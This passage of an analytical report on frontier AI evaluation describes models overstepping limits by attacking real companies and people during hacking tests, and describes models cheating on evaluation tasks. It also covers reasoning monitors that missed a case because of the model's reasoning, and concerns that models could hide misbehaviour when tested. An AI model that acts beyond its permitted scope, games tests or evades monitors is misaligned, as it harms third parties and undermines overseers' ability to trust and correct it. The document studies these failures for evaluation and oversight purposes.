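Anthropic then restarted the run from points before the upload and changed the evidence that the target was real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of the trials.

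A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of trials when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule in the opening prompt might therefore become less effective during runs like these, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. But the model had already begun a harmful course of action when it got the reminder. A rule given at the start might work better, as the more explicit ban on internet use did in AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra.

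Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the trials that Anthropic restarted.

These experiments are limited because Anthropic was investigating its own models, used AI systems to classify much of the output, and restarted runs that already contained misbehaviour. But its conclusion is more credible because it replaced one that was more favourable to its models.

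AISI's case also supports the conclusion, because internet access was a deliberate part of that test, so a false statement that the model was offline can't explain why Mythos 5 targeted real people. But AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible by permitted means. Opus 4.7 had similar trouble reaching its intended target in Anthropic's test. Impossible tasks may lead models to look for other routes, although AISI saw the behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

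The incidents also show a weakness in dividing tests by subject, because the evidence of an alignment problem was in the records of dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's alignment testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and signs of both simulation and reality. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

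METR agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's cases independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, so the judgement of misalignment is still Anthropic's own. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its incident.

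### Where the handover mattered

The handover from Irregular to the developer probably contributed to Anthropic's cases and to those that OpenAI attributed to a misunderstanding. For Meta and Google, the published evidence shows only that a supplier's environment was faulty, and any division of duties between them and Irregular may have been clear.

Sharing a supplier affected when the problem came to light. Gemini's intrusions happened in May, but months passed before anyone looked, and Google learned of them only at the end of July, around the time Anthropic told Irregular about its own findings. If Anthropic's notice on 27 July was the first Irregular had heard of the problem, Irregular told its other customers within days.

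The public found out later. Irregular held back its report until its customers had commented, out of respect for their disclosure processes. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google thought its case did not require public disclosure and confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The confirmation came seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

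Constantin argues that the events were mostly a failure to manage one supplier, although they looked like four companies each losing control of a model. This is right about the open network but leaves out Anthropic's evidence about the models. That evidence also doesn't fit well with Constantin's description of a model doing "what the exercise asked".

Irregular says that different models attacked the same real website and that several of its customers were involved, so one small company may have been the target of several developers' tests. Irregular says it ensured that the affected parties were notified, and Anthropic and Google each say they contacted theirs, but none of the three explains who coordinated the messages. Irregular now wants companies to agree in advance how to share transcripts and other evidence after an incident.

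AISI's incident resulted from its own decision to leave the internet on, not from a handover. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider this risk quickly enough as models improved. It could stop everything within an hour because it controlled the environment, the logs and access to the models. Its speed was also partly luck, because it had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring happened to detect the traffic.

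### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

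Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- Evaluators should run tests without internet access by default, with the connection verified before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to see whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside its scope.
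- They should first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- The prompt should say which targets and actions the exercise allows. It should tell the model not to use the internet instead of stating that there is none.
- A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes beyond the permitted scope.

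Anthropic has resumed outside tests under these rules. The rule on wording would have helped even with the network misconfigured, because an instruction not to use the internet still applies when the internet is accessible. Monitors that read the model's reasoning are less dependable. When Anthropic tried new ones on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably.

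Better containment is still needed because newer models continue to misbehave. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that the intended solution works. Irregular has expanded its manual review of runs and created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching website after a test is written. Google said it worked with Irregular on the changes to its testing.

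These measures may make some tests less realistic. Irregular and AISI both argue that hacking tests sometimes need internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. An evaluator that follows Anthropic's default should therefore disclose that when it reports a low score.

In its new practices, Anthropic requires someone to verify the network before every evaluation but doesn't specify who. It assigns the search for escape routes and the check for a solution to its evaluation partners, and they are presumably meant to verify the network too, since the rules are for them. A written agreement for each test could name the person who checks the connection and the person at the developer who confirms the result before the first run.

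## Why evaluators of the same model report different results

Two evaluators can follow their instructions, keep a model inside its practice network and still publish different scores for it. In late 2024, in the first joint exercise of an international network of government institutes, teams from the United States, the UK and Singapore gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American team measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

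The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

In another test, the scores differed because the evaluators prompted the model differently, so debugging could not remove the gap. The model answered questions about a passage and had to notice when the passage contained no answer. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The model scored 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the UK's, which both used basic instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the American score is a better estimate of what the model can do with a good prompt, and the British score is a better estimate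 of what it does with a plain one. When two scores differ, readers therefore have to find out whether one evaluator made an error or the two measured different things.

### Versions, safeguards and providers

Evaluators may test different versions of a model under the same name. Before OpenAI released o1, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested an early version that lacked some of the planned safeguards and often mishandled tools and output formats (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They adapted their agents to compensate, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

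Even a released model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. A provider may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or limit how much text it can handle. The network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), covers this problem in its first guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. This can expose a faulty copy of the model, but evaluators who look for bugs only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up with the developer's scores.

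Safeguards affect results mainly through refusals, which different tests can score in opposite ways. If a model refuses to write an attack program, a safeguard test counts this as a success, while a capability test may record that the model was unable to write it. In the network's third exercise, a model passed if it refused a harmful request and failed if it refused a harmless one. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many results were affected by refusals.

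### Tokens, tools and attempts

A tenfold larger token budget improved performance by up to 59% in AISI's test on a practice network, but more tokens don't always help. The full report on the international network's third exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), covers two openly available models attempting hacking challenges. Both got most of their successes with fewer than 1 million tokens. Raising one model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder set of challenges. The model was mostly repeating itself, so an evaluator who saw only that it kept running out of tokens would have wrongly blamed the limit.

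The effect of a missing tool also depends on the token budget. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, both models found workarounds and their success rates fell only slightly. But on one set of challenges, one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. With a tight budget, a small difference between two harnesses could therefore cause a large difference in scores.

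The exercise also varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier challenges by about 39%. The other model's score hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness. Two evaluators who report the same temperature may therefore have tested with different amounts of randomness if their other settings differed.

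Evaluators who make several attempts at each task must also decide how to score them. They can average over all attempts, or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds (called pass@10 when there are ten attempts). If a model had a 10% chance of success on each of ten attempts at every task, it would be expected to score 10% by the first rule and about 65% by the second.

The difference is usually smaller, because a model solves many tasks nearly every time and others never. On 40 hacking challenges, o1 averaged 35% and scored 45% by pass@10. The choice of metric probably mattered more in the network's third exercise, where the two models had mixed results on 49% and 57% of the easier challenges. The average there was steady after five attempts per task, and another five did little to reduce the uncertainty.

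### Different tasks and different marking

In the third exercise, the choice between two sets of hacking challenges affected success more than any setting the institutes varied. The choice of tasks also seems to explain much of the difference between the American and British results for o1.

| Institute and tasks | How it scored them | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | Solved at least once in 10 attempts | 45% | 35% |
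| UK: hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | Solved at least once in 10 attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks for a security apprentice | Solved at least once in 10 attempts | 36% | 46% |
| US: 9 machine-learning challenges | Improvement over a starting point, with the best human result as 100% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software tasks | Success on a single attempt | 50% | 67% |

o1 appeared to be ahead of its rivals in US AISI's hacking tests but level or behind in UK AISI's. Both institutes used the same basic agent design, but o1's lead in the US test came from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. A set of tasks with less cryptography would not have shown this strength. The samples were also small, and UK AISI considered the differences between models in its hacking results to be within the margin of error. Both institutes note that their error bars don't cover the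 effect of a different agent design, so the real uncertainty was larger.

Even a single report can contain two different results for the same test. The summary of the o1 report gives the model 46% on the apprentice tasks, but the detailed results give 36%.

Evaluators sometimes change a test without changing its name. OpenAI converted a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions before giving it to its o3 model. US AISI made a similar change to some biology questions for o1, and the model generally did worse without the options. Some of its open-ended answers were marked wrong for being off by one, such as 380 when the answer key had 379. In a multiple-choice test, the model would have seen that 380 was not an option.

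Automated marking adds variation. In the third exercise, two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely. One disagreed with human labellers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, the humans marked it as a failure, while some AI judges marked it as a pass.

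Faults in the test environment can have similar effects. Seah and colleagues searched the records of failed hacking runs for signs of missing files, broken services and similar problems. They found these in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. The search could not prove that the other faults caused failures, and a stronger model might have worked around them. But an evaluator who repaired the environment first would probably have reported higher scores.

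### The people a model is measured against

Many reports compare a model with human experts, and here too the result depends on the set-up. US AISI tested o1 on 33 questions about cloning DNA and compared its score with those other researchers had collected from biologists, who had been free to use software. With a Python environment and one answer per question, o1 did worse than the biologists. When US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched them, so either "below expert level" or "at expert level" would have been an accurate description of the model.

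The biologists could skip questions, but US AISI did not let the models do so. US AISI therefore also adjusted the biologists' results, giving them the score they could have expected from guessing on the questions they skipped. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists other choices that affect a human baseline, including internet access, time limits, payment for good performance and the participants' expertise.

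The choice of people is especially important for METR's time horizons, because METR expresses its results in human working time. METR mostly pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt its tasks, and they start with little knowledge of the software involved. METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need. If people who knew the software took half as long on every task, the model's time horizon would also be half as long, even though its performance hadn't changed.

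### Cheating and contamination

Cheating by the model can change a result more than any of these choices. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tests by exploiting faults in them. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

The choice of how to count cheating mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its simple harness. METR's estimate was 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The estimates differed by a factor of more than twenty, compared with a factor of two for GPT-5.4. Even the lower estimate had a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.

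METR's method helps explain why. METR plots a model's success against the time each task takes a person, fits a curve to the results, and finds the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Only a few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model begins to fail. If the model cheats on those tasks and METR counts the runs as successes, few failures remain to lower the curve, and the estimate rises far beyond the length of the longest tasks. If METR discards the runs, it has no data for several of the tasks that matter most. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and that includes both the 270-hour estimate and the 71-hour estimate it got by discarding the runs.

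METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring legitimate work, but it may underestimate a model that cheated, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had seen no shortcut. The result also depends on how well METR detects cheating. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. An evaluator without the staff for this would probably miss more cheating and report a longer time horizon for the same model.

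Contamination means a model saw the tasks or their answers during training, or can find them online while it works. It raises scores, and the transcript may not show any cheating because the model may just remember the answer. An evaluator with private tasks may therefore get a lower score than one with public tasks, even if everything else is the same. OpenAI and NAAIMES recommend private tasks, but neither estimates how much contamination typically adds to scores.

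### Claims about capability, comparison and safeguards

Whether a difference in method is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook recommends a different set-up for each of three kinds of claim and lists the evidence a report should give.

| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do this | Harness, tools and advice used; budget, cost and time; why the set-up resembles what a capable user would do |
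| Comparison: one model does better than another | The shared tasks, tools, scoring, harness and budget; the cost or number of tokens used; any known limitations |
| Safeguards: the protections withstand a given attacker | The behaviour tested, the safeguards in place, the method of attack, the harness and the budget |

The distinction explains a problem in an earlier test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The institutes tuned their agents to Sonnet models, which made them less likely to miss a dangerous ability in the new model and so strengthened their claims about its capability. But the tuning also weakened any comparison with OpenAI's models, which were tested with agents tuned to a competitor's models, and the institutes warned readers about this.

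METR needs results that it can compare over time. When it moved its tests to new software and added tasks, it reported the change and retested models under the new set-up. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken the effect of the new software for progress in AI.

OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible shared harness for comparisons. Anyone can inspect and run it, so tests are easier to repeat. But OpenAI develops Codex alongside its own models, so a comparison that uses only Codex may favour those models. OpenAI also allows a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance, which would be fairer if the set included some from other developers.

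NAAIMES similarly distinguishes marking a model's answers from producing them. Evaluators should always mark answers the same way, but may vary prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best. By this rule, the teams in the 2024 exercise were right to correct how they extracted the maths answers, and the different prompts in the reading test were acceptable as long as each team disclosed its own.

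### Why alignment evaluations are harder to standardise

OpenAI's playbook leaves alignment evaluations unresolved because nobody yet understands well enough how the harness affects them. A harness that lets a model work for longer may change the kinds of misbehaviour that can occur. For example, a model that answers one question can lie, but one that works for ten hours can also hide files or give itself new permissions. An evaluator that settled on one harness would therefore partly determine which kinds of misbehaviour it could find.

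Capability tests also have a clearer target than alignment tests. One success without cheating proves that a model can do a task, and a better set-up brings the result closer to the model's limit. An alignment test estimates how often a model misbehaves, so it has no such limit to approach. The estimate depends on the situations the evaluator chooses, and nobody has a list of all the situations the model will meet. If two evaluators had each used a different one of AISI's two sets of rules for GPT-6 Astra, one would have reported attacks in 12% of runs and the other in 0.4%, without either making an error.

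Evaluators also choose how to handle samples in which the model seems to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo reported its result for GPT-5.5 together with how often the model seemed to recognise the test, as OpenAI recommends. Discarding those samples would have removed half the data and might have missed others, because a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it, as NAAIMES warns.

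Hiding a test from the agent being tested is difficult. AISI ran an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it, but the agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. In the network's third exercise, some agents carried out harmful tasks while remarking that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity for an official application and added a warning to use such simulations responsibly. An evaluator could treat this as evidence of a harmful tendency or as a harmless response to an obvious exercise.

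Even a low rate of misbehaviour may not be good news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to hide it. An evaluator who had not considered this possibility would report the same low rate as progress.

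The network's guidance also leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, tests of agents, and tests of safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will focus particularly on agents next. For now, evaluators have less shared guidance for resolving disagreements about a model's alignment than about its score on a set of questions.

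### What reports should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) presents a 28-item checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Not every item applies to every test, since some concern human graders and others automated graders. The table compares the checklist with the list at the end of OpenAI's playbook and with the network's guidance.

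| Information | STREAM | OpenAI's list | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token budget and number of attempts | Number of runs; no separate item for tokens | Yes, with time and cost | Number of attempts and reasoning effort |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Human comparison | Yes, or a reason for leaving it out | Not listed | Suggested where it suits the purpose |
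| Checks for cheating and contamination | No separate item | Yes | Yes |
| Results that would change the conclusion | Yes | Not listed | Outside its scope |
| Disagreements about what the results mean | Yes | Not listed | Outside its scope |
| Full logs | Not required | Not required | Evaluators should keep them |

STREAM is the most demanding about how developers interpret results. It calls for developers to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and how much time they had to consider the results before release. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome score. But STREAM doesn't measure the quality of the test itself, so a developer could satisfy the whole list by fully disclosing the details of a poor test.

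McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to hacking and AI research. Much of it would transfer, but tests of agents would need new items on token budgets, cheating and faults in the environment, which caused some of the largest differences between evaluators. OpenAI's list covers token budgets and cheating, and its playbook mentions broken tasks elsewhere, but the list omits statistical uncertainty. Anyone comparing two evaluators' results on an agent would do best to ask for the information on both lists.

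Some details of biological tests could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers leave these out of the public report if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The EU's Code of Practice is more general. According to NAAIMES, it requires evaluations to be valid within the test, valid in the real world and reproducible. The network based much of its guidance on CAISI's (2026) draft practices for automated tests.

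### Reconciling scores of 30% and 55%

Suppose two evaluators give the same model the same 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Evaluator A reports a success rate of 30% and evaluator B reports 55%. Readers can't tell from the published figures alone whether A and B disagree about the model. The table shows what happens when the evaluators compare their records.

| Record | What A and B discover | A | B |
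|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | | 30% | 55% |
| Scoring rule and the result of every attempt | A averaged over 400 attempts. B counted tasks solved at least once. They apply B's rule to both. | 16 of 40 (40%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Transcripts and the rule on cheating | In B's test, the model solved two tasks only by finding an answer file. A had already counted such attempts as failures. | 16 of 40 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
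| Model version, safeguards and refusals | A used the public version, which refused three tasks every time. B used a helpful-only version, which solved two of those three. They leave out all three. | 16 of 37 (43%) | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| Tokens used in each attempt | A stopped at 10 million and B at 100 million. In B's test, the model solved one task only after passing 10 million. | 16 of 37 (43%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

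A difference of one task could easily be due to chance, so A and B barely disagree about the model. Of the original 25-point gap, 10 points came from the scoring rule and 5 from cheating that B missed. Missing the cheating was the only error, and B should correct its result to 50%.

The other differences arise because A and B asked different questions. A measured how often a single attempt succeeds with the public model and a modest budget. B measured how many tasks a persistent attacker could complete with a large budget and no safeguards. The developer can publish 30% and 50% side by side if it labels them properly. B's figure matters more for deciding whether the model has a dangerous ability, and A's for estimating what ordinary users could do with it.

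The comparison of token budgets is the least certain step. Seah and colleagues used the same method when they counted how many successes would have fitted within smaller limits. But a model that knows it has 100 million tokens may work more slowly than one with 10 million, so the model might still have solved the last task within A's limit. Rerunning that task with the smaller budget would settle this.

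If the same corrections had left A with 8 tasks out of 37 and B with 17, they would have given different answers to the same question, and at least one of their evaluations would probably have a fault. A could first run B's harness on the disputed tasks. If the model solved them, A's own harness was too weak. If the model still failed, A and B could check whether both providers were running the same version of the model with the same settings, and whether A's practice network had missing files or broken services. They would need the logs, the exact version of the test code, and the name of each provider, all of which NAAIMES advises evaluators to record.

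## Relying on work that cannot be fully inspected

Evaluators need each other's records to work out why their scores differ, but they often can't see them. Lead auditors have a similar problem, because component auditors usually send them a summary, called the reporting package, instead of their full records. This is partly because nobody at the lead firm has time to read every file from twenty countries. Secrecy or privacy laws may also forbid a component auditor from sending its files abroad, or the auditor may owe its client confidentiality.

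The lead auditor can sometimes read the component auditor's files at its office or discuss them on a call. Otherwise it has to trust that the summary matches the work. A component auditor that left its audit programme (the list of procedures it should carry out) blank could produce a summary that looks the same as one from an auditor that completed every step.

### Faults that lead auditors find

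Downey and Westermann (2021), in *Challenging Global Group Audits*, surveyed and interviewed people who lead group audits from the United States. These leaders routinely judged component auditors' work or its documentation to be insufficient, inappropriate or too late to meet US standards and deadlines. They believed some component auditors were unable or unwilling to comply, and that others had misunderstood the instructions because of limited English or a different interpretation of the standards.

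The lead auditor's next step should depend on the cause. Clearer questions may resolve a misunderstanding, but they won't help a team that lacks the skill to do the work. If a team seems unwilling, the lead auditor has reason to doubt its answers too and should look at the records.

The study gives only the view of the lead auditors, who blamed component auditors for almost every problem. Downey and Westermann call this attitude ethnocentric. Component auditors might blame lead auditors for not responding, since fewer than half of the component auditors in Wood's survey had received any review comments.

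Sunderland and Trompeter (2017), in *Multinational Group Audits*, add problems with internal controls to the problems that an international review of the group audit standard had raised. Controls are especially hard to judge from a summary. A lead auditor can compare a figure for unpaid invoices with the company's accounts, but "managers approve all credit sales" describes what people do every day, and the lead auditor can't assess it without knowing how the component auditor checked.

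### What inspection results can show

The best-known evidence that this work often falls short comes from 2013, when PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in about 42% of the pieces of work they inspected from foreign firms assisting lead auditors. That is a share of the inspected work, not of all such work or all group audits. A deficiency usually means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence, so the accounts may still have been correct.

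The figure is also more than ten years old, and US rules on group audits have changed since. But regulators kept raising concerns after 2013, including the PCAOB in 2016 and an international forum of audit regulators in 2021 (Borkus, de Boer and colleagues, 2022, *The effects of self-esteem and perspective-taking on group auditor's review actions*).

Inspectors choose work partly because it looks risky, so the deficiency rate they find can be much higher than the rate across all work. Suppose component auditors complete 1,000 pieces of work in a year, of which 100 are risky and 900 are routine. If 40% of the risky pieces and 10% of the routine ones are deficient, the overall rate is 13%. Inspectors who chose 80 risky pieces and 20 routine ones would expect to find deficiencies in 34% of them. If the inspectors got better at spotting risky work, the rate they found would rise even if the quality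 of the auditors' work stayed the same.

Published reviews of AI developers may be biased in the opposite direction. Developers usually decide whether to allow an outside review, and those with something to hide have less reason to agree.

### Getting reviewers to follow up

A lead auditor who notices a weakness in a reporting package must still decide what to do about it. Borkus and colleagues gave 103 audit partners and managers a component auditor's findings on a warranty provision, the money a company sets aside to repair or replace faulty products, and asked them to choose their next steps. The researchers also measured each participant's self-esteem and prompted some participants to take a regulator's perspective.

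Participants with higher self-esteem planned more effective next steps, and so did those who received the prompt. The researchers found no support for their expectation that the prompt would help confident auditors most.

The result for the prompt is more useful than the one for self-esteem, because a firm can add a prompt to every review. It is also better evidence of cause and effect, since the researchers controlled who received the prompt but could only measure self-esteem. They describe self-esteem as including a tendency to challenge other people's work, so its link with more challenging next steps may be partly circular. Participants only planned their follow-up, and carrying it out would have meant asking a colleague abroad for more work shortly before a deadline.

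Before reading an evaluator's conclusion, AI reviewers could similarly write down what a regulator would want to see. This might help most when the reviewer has worked closely with the people under review. Borkus and colleagues point out that lead auditors have to switch between cooperating with component auditors and judging them.

### What AI evaluators can see

AI evaluators deal mainly with the developer, so they probably learn about most of each other's work from the public system card. The table shows what a second evaluator might be able to see. The entry on classified results is an inference from how governments handle secrets.

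| Evidence | What a second evaluator might see | Why the rest may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A version the developer chooses, for a limited time | Security, cost and the release date |
| Chain of thought | The full text, a summary or nothing | The developer treats it as confidential |
| Test questions | A few published examples | Future models could learn the answers |
| Classified results | A bare conclusion at most | Secrecy law |
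| The developer's own results | The system card, sometimes with a private statement | Trade secrets and dangerous details |
| Another evaluator's findings | The text that the developer has approved | Confidentiality agreements |

Evaluators also withhold details of their work. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR published an appendix on its methods after investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but did not publish its prompts or code.

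*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* offers a common vocabulary for access. It separates access to the model, time, and information about the model, and combines them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, and control over safety filters | System prompt, outline of the training data, performance of the safeguards, and the developer's assertions about its own tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
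| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | A large jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspection and alteration of the model's internal computations | Full internal reports and transcripts, and details of the training data | A release decision that depends on the results |

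The first two levels call for at least 20 business days, and the third calls for more. When the taxonomy appeared in January 2026, no developer seemed to have given outsiders white-box access to a closed model or more than 20 business days with one.

The information column matters most to someone checking another party's work. An evaluator at AL1 can test the model thoroughly but can't check the developer's own tests, because it sees only assertions about them. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation was useful, but METR would have needed the results themselves to verify it. Full transcripts of the developer's tests come only at AL3, so an evaluator could need the highest level of access to answer a simple question about how the developer counted failures. The taxonomy lets developers mix levels, and a developer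 could reasonably offer AL3 information with AL1 access to the model.

Developers often give security as a reason for restricting access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make this reason more specific. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix sets six types of access, ranging from questioning the model to its computing infrastructure, against these security risks:

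- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

The matrix gives each combination an indicative severity rating. Hurel and colleagues then propose protections, such as accounts that expire, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them.

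A developer that refuses access could use the matrix to name the risk it has in mind. Reading a few hundred old test transcripts wouldn't let an evaluator copy the model's weights, for example, so a developer worried about theft would need another reason to withhold them. The matrix also shows that apparently harmless access carries some risk, since someone who can only query a model might still use its answers to train an imitation of it.

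The severity ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. In one real example that is close to an evaluation, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Google supported the project and AI companies took part in the workshops, so some participants had an interest in limiting access. Even so, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions.

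They also borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 but change what some of them cover, moving the raw chain of thought and the system prompt from AL1 to AL2. "AL1 access" could therefore include these two items or not, so an evaluator that reports it should also list what it saw.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In these reviews, METR is like a lead auditor reading a reporting package, except that Anthropic writes the package about itself and METR cannot stop a release.

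The reviews began with a pilot, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. METR cautioned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and saw five passages that the public version left out (METR, 2026).

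The table compares three later reviews. "Automated research" refers to the risk from AI doing research and development, including research on AI itself.

| Report and subject | What METR saw | View of Anthropic's conclusion | View of the evidence or presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, automated research | The public report, a private supplement and material from the March review | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate to support the conclusion |
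| August 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| August 2026, automated research | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold | Public report understated the acceleration |

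### The survey with a missing answer

In its February report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. For example, if nine people say that a model can't do their job and a tenth doesn't reply, "none of ten said yes" overstates the result, because the tenth might have said yes.

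A reader of the summary could hardly have noticed this. METR also had the list of survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with participants, and some results from monitoring for faster AI research.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Quoting only METR's agreement would be accurate but would leave out its reliance on this other evidence.

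METR also published two reviews because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. One covered the original and the other covered the expected changes, and METR recommended that readers use the first. METR (2026) had similarly reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report separately. A review of only the corrected text would not have shown readers how good the evidence was when Anthropic first drew its conclusion.

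### Withheld examples of weak monitoring

METR had much less information when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They therefore had to trust Anthropic's descriptions of its tests, incidents and monitoring.

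The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for long as models improve.

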